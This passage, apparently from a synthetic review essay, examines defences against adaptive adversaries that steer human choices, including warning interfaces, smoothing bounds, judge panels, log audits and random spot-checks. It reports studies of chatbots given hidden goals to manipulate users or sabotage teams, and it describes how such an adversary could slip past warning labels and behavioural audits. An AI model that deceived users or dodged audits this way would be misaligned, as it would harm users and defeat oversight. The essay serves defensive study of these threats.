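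Warnings can also appear during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some of them used an interface that labelled the chatbot's manipulative tactics and explained the incentives that might lie behind them. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's goal. Again, the study had no honest chatbot for comparison.

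The effect probably depends on how the chatbot behaves. In a pilot study with 12 people, the chatbot was often so obviously manipulative that participants noticed without help and had little use for the labels, so Smith and colleagues made it subtler for the main experiment. A real adversary could do the same to get past the interface. The pilot version of the interface recognised 17 tactics, and an adversary would have good reason to look for others.

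People can also benefit from a warning without recognising manipulation themselves. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to behave manipulatively. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced compliance with the chatbot's recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance, although groups of about 30 are too small to rule out a useful effect. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the group that received the effective warnings was no better at flagging them. An evaluator who tests only whether people can identify manipulation may therefore overlook a protection that reduces compliance, or approve one that does not reduce it.

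Phishing training is perhaps the closest human equivalent of adversarial training, because employees receive mock attacks at work and get an explanation if they click. Counting only clicks has the same weakness as showing people only false claims, since an employee who ignores all email gets a perfect score. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 emails are attacks. Training that cuts the click rate on them from 20% to 10% prevents one click for every 2,000 emails. If it also raises the share of genuine emails that people ignore from 1% to 3%, they miss about 40 more genuine emails for each click prevented. That may be worthwhile if one click can shut down a hospital, but the employer needs both figures to decide. The mock attacks should also change as employees learn, or the training will prepare them only for older attacks.

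### Noise and groups of judges

Randomised smoothing protects a classifier by adding random noise to many copies of an input and choosing the label the classifier gives most often. The noise makes the probability of each label change only gradually as the input changes, so engineers can prove that no alteration below a certain size changes the answer. People's choices are already noisy, which raises the question of whether a similar guarantee applies to them.

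For a person who follows the softmax rule, it does. Let D be the difference between the two estimates, Q_A − Q_B. The probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−βD)), and its slope with respect to D is

β × P(A) × (1 − P(A)).

The product P(A) × (1 − P(A)) is largest at P(A) = 0.5, where it equals 1/4. The slope therefore never exceeds β/4, and

change in P(A) ≤ β × (change in D) / 4.

With β = 5, an adversary that shifts D by 0.1 can change the probability of a choice by at most 12.5 percentage points. If it can shift both estimates by 0.1 in opposite directions, D changes by 0.2 and the limit doubles.

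The guarantee covers a single choice, but shifts can add up over a session. The table shows what happens if the adversary moves D by 0.1 in the same direction on each trial, starting with an undecided person.

| Trials | Total shift in D | Limit on the change in P(A) | Actual change from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 12.5 points | 12.2 points |
| 2 | 0.2 | 25 points | 23.1 points |
| 4 | 0.4 | 50 points | 38.1 points |
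| 8 | 0.8 | 100 points | 48.2 points |

After four trials, the limit no longer rules out complete control of an undecided person, and after eight it no longer rules out complete control of anyone. Forgetting can slow this loss of protection. If an adversary can change each payoff by at most 0.02, a Q-learner's estimates drift by at most 0.02, provided the learner makes the same choices it would have made without the tampering. Once the tampering changes a choice, the learner receives different payoffs and the 0.02 bound no longer holds. In the reward task, the adversary can turn a 0 into a 1, so forgetting gives no useful guarantee there.

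Noisier choices would give a stronger guarantee but lead to worse decisions. With β = 1, a shift of 0.1 changes the probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. But if A really is better by 0.5, this person picks it only 62% of the time, compared with 92% at β = 5.

Noise can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Athalye and colleagues got past randomised defences by averaging the gradient over the randomness. An adversary that has to learn from one person needs more responses if that person is erratic, but an adversary with a good stand-in model or thousands of similar users can average over the model's outputs or those users' responses instead.

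Randomised smoothing also relies on a vote. One person can't answer the same question a thousand times afresh, but a group of judges can vote instead. Suppose an attack raises each judge's error rate to 20%. If five judges err independently, the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time.

An attack can cause many people to make the same error, which makes a majority vote less reliable. Suppose that all five judges give the same answer in half of the cases and err independently in the other half. The majority is then wrong 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5.8% = 12.9% of the time. Even a panel of thousands would be wrong in 10% of cases. The altered images of Elsayed and colleagues pushed hurried viewers towards a chosen category, so judges who glance at the same picture could well share an error.

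A shared adviser creates the same problem, so three judges who consult the same assistant may be little safer than one. In *Learning to Lie*, teams of three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant whose hidden goal was to make them fail. The assistant learned a model of how the team's trust changed and used that model to harm the group's decisions.

Groups help more when their members see different evidence. If two players in the reward task faced the same fixed schedule, one could always choose A and the other always B. When they compared their results, they would learn that each option gave a reward 25 times. A closed-loop adversary could respond by assigning different rewards to each player, which would make their comparison misleading.

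### Auditing behaviour logs

If people can't recognise steering while it happens, someone else may be able to find it in the records. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) proposes an audit based on logs of people's choices. The audit fits a recurrent network with only four cells, which is few enough to map how the network's preferences change when the same event keeps happening. A preference at which the network settles is called a fixed point, or attractor. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024) had already used small networks to study human choice in this way in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*.

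In a two-option task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from log-odds of −0.24 (a probability of 44%) to +1.11 (75%) under an adversary, where zero means indifference. If positive values mean picking the same option again, people under attack would keep returning to an option that had stopped giving rewards. A plain Q-learner wouldn't do this, because its estimate for that option would fall to zero and leave it indifferent at best. The audit would extract this fixed point for each user and flag anyone whose value drifts outside the range found in ordinary behaviour.

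A fixed point is where the fitted model would end up, which may be far from what a person does. In a go/no-go task, the fixed point for holding back moved from −2.81 to +1.32, or from 6% to 79%. But Dezfouli and colleagues' go/no-go adversary added only about two errors in 350 trials. If the audited attack was similar, most people never came close to the new fixed point. Comparing networks fitted to sessions with and without an adversary also raises the question of whether people changed how they chose, or chose the same way but saw different rewards.

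George and colleagues report that a person's fixed point before an attack predicts their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36% of people resisted, and they had started out nearly indifferent. The correlation could help decide whom to protect, but it may be partly an artefact. The slope, −0.86 log-odds units per unit of baseline, suggests that susceptibility was calculated as the change from that same baseline. If so, anyone whose baseline was measured too low by chance would seem to change more.

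If the measurements before and after the attack were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between baseline and change would be −0.71 and the slope would be −1. A slope of −0.86 means that a person whose baseline is one unit higher ends up only 0.14 units higher after the attack, so the baseline would be a poor predictor of where someone ends up. Testing the prediction properly would require two separate measurements before the attack, one to make the prediction and one to calculate the change.

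Auditing individual users also produces false alarms. Suppose an audit catches 80% of the people an adversary is steering and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If an adversary is steering 1,000 of a million users, the audit raises 800 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Auditing a whole platform is more promising, because a small shift in the average of thousands of users is easier to detect than a shift in one person. But people also change their habits when a product improves or a shop holds a sale, so a shift doesn't prove that an adversary caused it.

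Acting on false alarms can do more harm than the attacks. *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns* (2019) gives the example of a program that sorts numbers into two classes. Its detector flags numbers near the boundary between the classes as attacks, and the program reverses its decision on them. In ordinary use most of the flagged numbers are genuine, so these reversals lower accuracy from 93% to 79%.

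An adversary that knows about an audit can also try to avoid it. One of the six defences that Athalye and colleagues broke completely came from a paper on detecting adversarial examples. In the reward task, the adversary could fit the same four-cell network to its stand-in model and reject any schedule that moves the fixed point too far. The audit might still be worth having, because avoiding it limits the adversary's choice of schedules. If the best undetected schedule reaches a target share of 56% instead of 70%, the audit has cut the adversary's advantage over chance from 20 percentage points to 6 without raising an alarm. An evaluator should therefore report the target share an adversary can reach undetected, along with the false alarm rate.

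### Limiting what the adversary can do and see

Zhu suggests limiting an adversary's control over the learner as a general defence, but doesn't test it. Experiments by Sasnauskas and colleagues provide some evidence from machines. When an attacker could alter 40% of the rewards, cutting its budget from 3 to 1 reduced an untrained network's regret from 58.2 to 31.6. Without an attack, the regret was 11.5.

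Limiting what the attacker can see may matter as much as limiting how many rewards it can alter. An untrained network had a regret of 60.2 when a closed-loop attacker altered 10% of the rewards, and 61.6 when an open-loop attacker altered 40%. The closed-loop figure is imprecise, and both attacks were designed for a different network, but the closed-loop attacker did about as much damage while altering a quarter as many rewards. A rule that caps the number of altered rewards but ignores what data the attacker gets back could therefore give a false sense of safety.

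Making the records less reliable is one way to restrict measurement. Suppose a browser reports each choice wrongly 25% of the time. A true rate of 55% then looks like 52.5%, and telling it apart from 50% takes about 3,100 responses instead of 780. This slows an adversary that has to learn about one person from scratch, but does less against one that already has a good stand-in model. It also makes the data less useful for honest purposes, such as recommending films. Response times are easier to withhold, since most services can work without them.

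Another protection is to give the person more feedback. The reward task would seem much fairer if players saw what the option they didn't choose would have paid, because the adversary could no longer hide B's rewards. But this doesn't fully protect a Q-learner. Suppose the adversary rewards A on every third trial for the first 75 trials, then rewards B on each of the last 25. A learner with α = 0.3 and β = 5 that updates both estimates would pick A about 82% of the time in the first part and 6% in the second, for a target share of 63%. The adversary gains by spreading out A's rewards, which keeps A slightly ahead for a long time, and bunching B's rewards into a short period. The player could at least count the payoffs afterwards and see that neither option paid more.

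Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that an AI held to human length and speed persuades less, which gives some support to limits on length. A limit on session length also removes the late trials, in which tired people make more errors, and stops an adversary from using early trials to prepare for later ones. But the person's memory carries over between sessions, so if the adversary can continue the next day, ten sessions of ten trials may not be much safer than one session of 100. Limits should therefore apply to everything the same operator shows a person over weeks or months. The operator usually holds the only complete record, so someone else needs access to the logs to enforce the limit.

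### Becoming harder to predict

A target that learns can also resist an adaptive adversary. *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games* (Harré, 2018) reanalysed an experiment in which three monkeys played a guessing game against a computer. A monkey earned a reward when it picked the same side as the computer. The computer tried to predict the monkey's choice and pick the other side. One program looked for patterns in the monkey's past choices, and a more capable program also looked at how those choices depended on past rewards.

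Harré measured how much the previous round revealed about a monkey's next choice, from 0 bits to 1 bit (complete predictability). All three monkeys became less predictable over time against the more capable program and more predictable against the simpler one. One monkey's choices against the simpler program came to depend almost entirely on the last reward, but that program did not check for this pattern, so the habit did the monkey little harm. The monkeys seem to have developed resistance specific to what their opponent could exploit, much like the network that had trained only against open-loop attackers.

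People in the reward task have much less chance to adapt like this. The monkeys played between 28,000 and 70,000 rounds against each program and lost a reward every time the computer predicted correctly. A person plays 100 rounds and loses hardly anything by being steered, so there is little to learn from.

Someone who suspects they are facing an adversary can deliberately make unpredictable choices. A player who tosses a coin on every trial chooses the target 50% of the time on average, whatever the adversary does, and collects an average of 25 rewards, about as many as the players steered by the pattern-based schedule. But tossing a coin loses rewards when one option is better. If A gives a reward 80% of the time and B 20%, a player who tosses a coin is rewarded on half the trials on average, while one who always chooses A is rewarded on 80%.

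A compromise is to toss the coin on a random quarter of the trials and judge the options only by the rewards from those trials. The adversary can't tell which trials these are, so it can't choose what the player sees on them. In 100 trials, this samples each option about 12 times, which is enough to reveal only a very large difference. Over 1,000 trials, the standard error of the difference between the options falls to about 5 percentage points.

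The same idea works for advice. If a doctor checks a random tenth of an AI system's recommendations, the system can't predict which ones will be checked. With five bad recommendations, the chance of catching at least one is 41%, since 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. If the doctor checks only the cases that look suspicious, an adversary can learn which cases those are and put its errors elsewhere.
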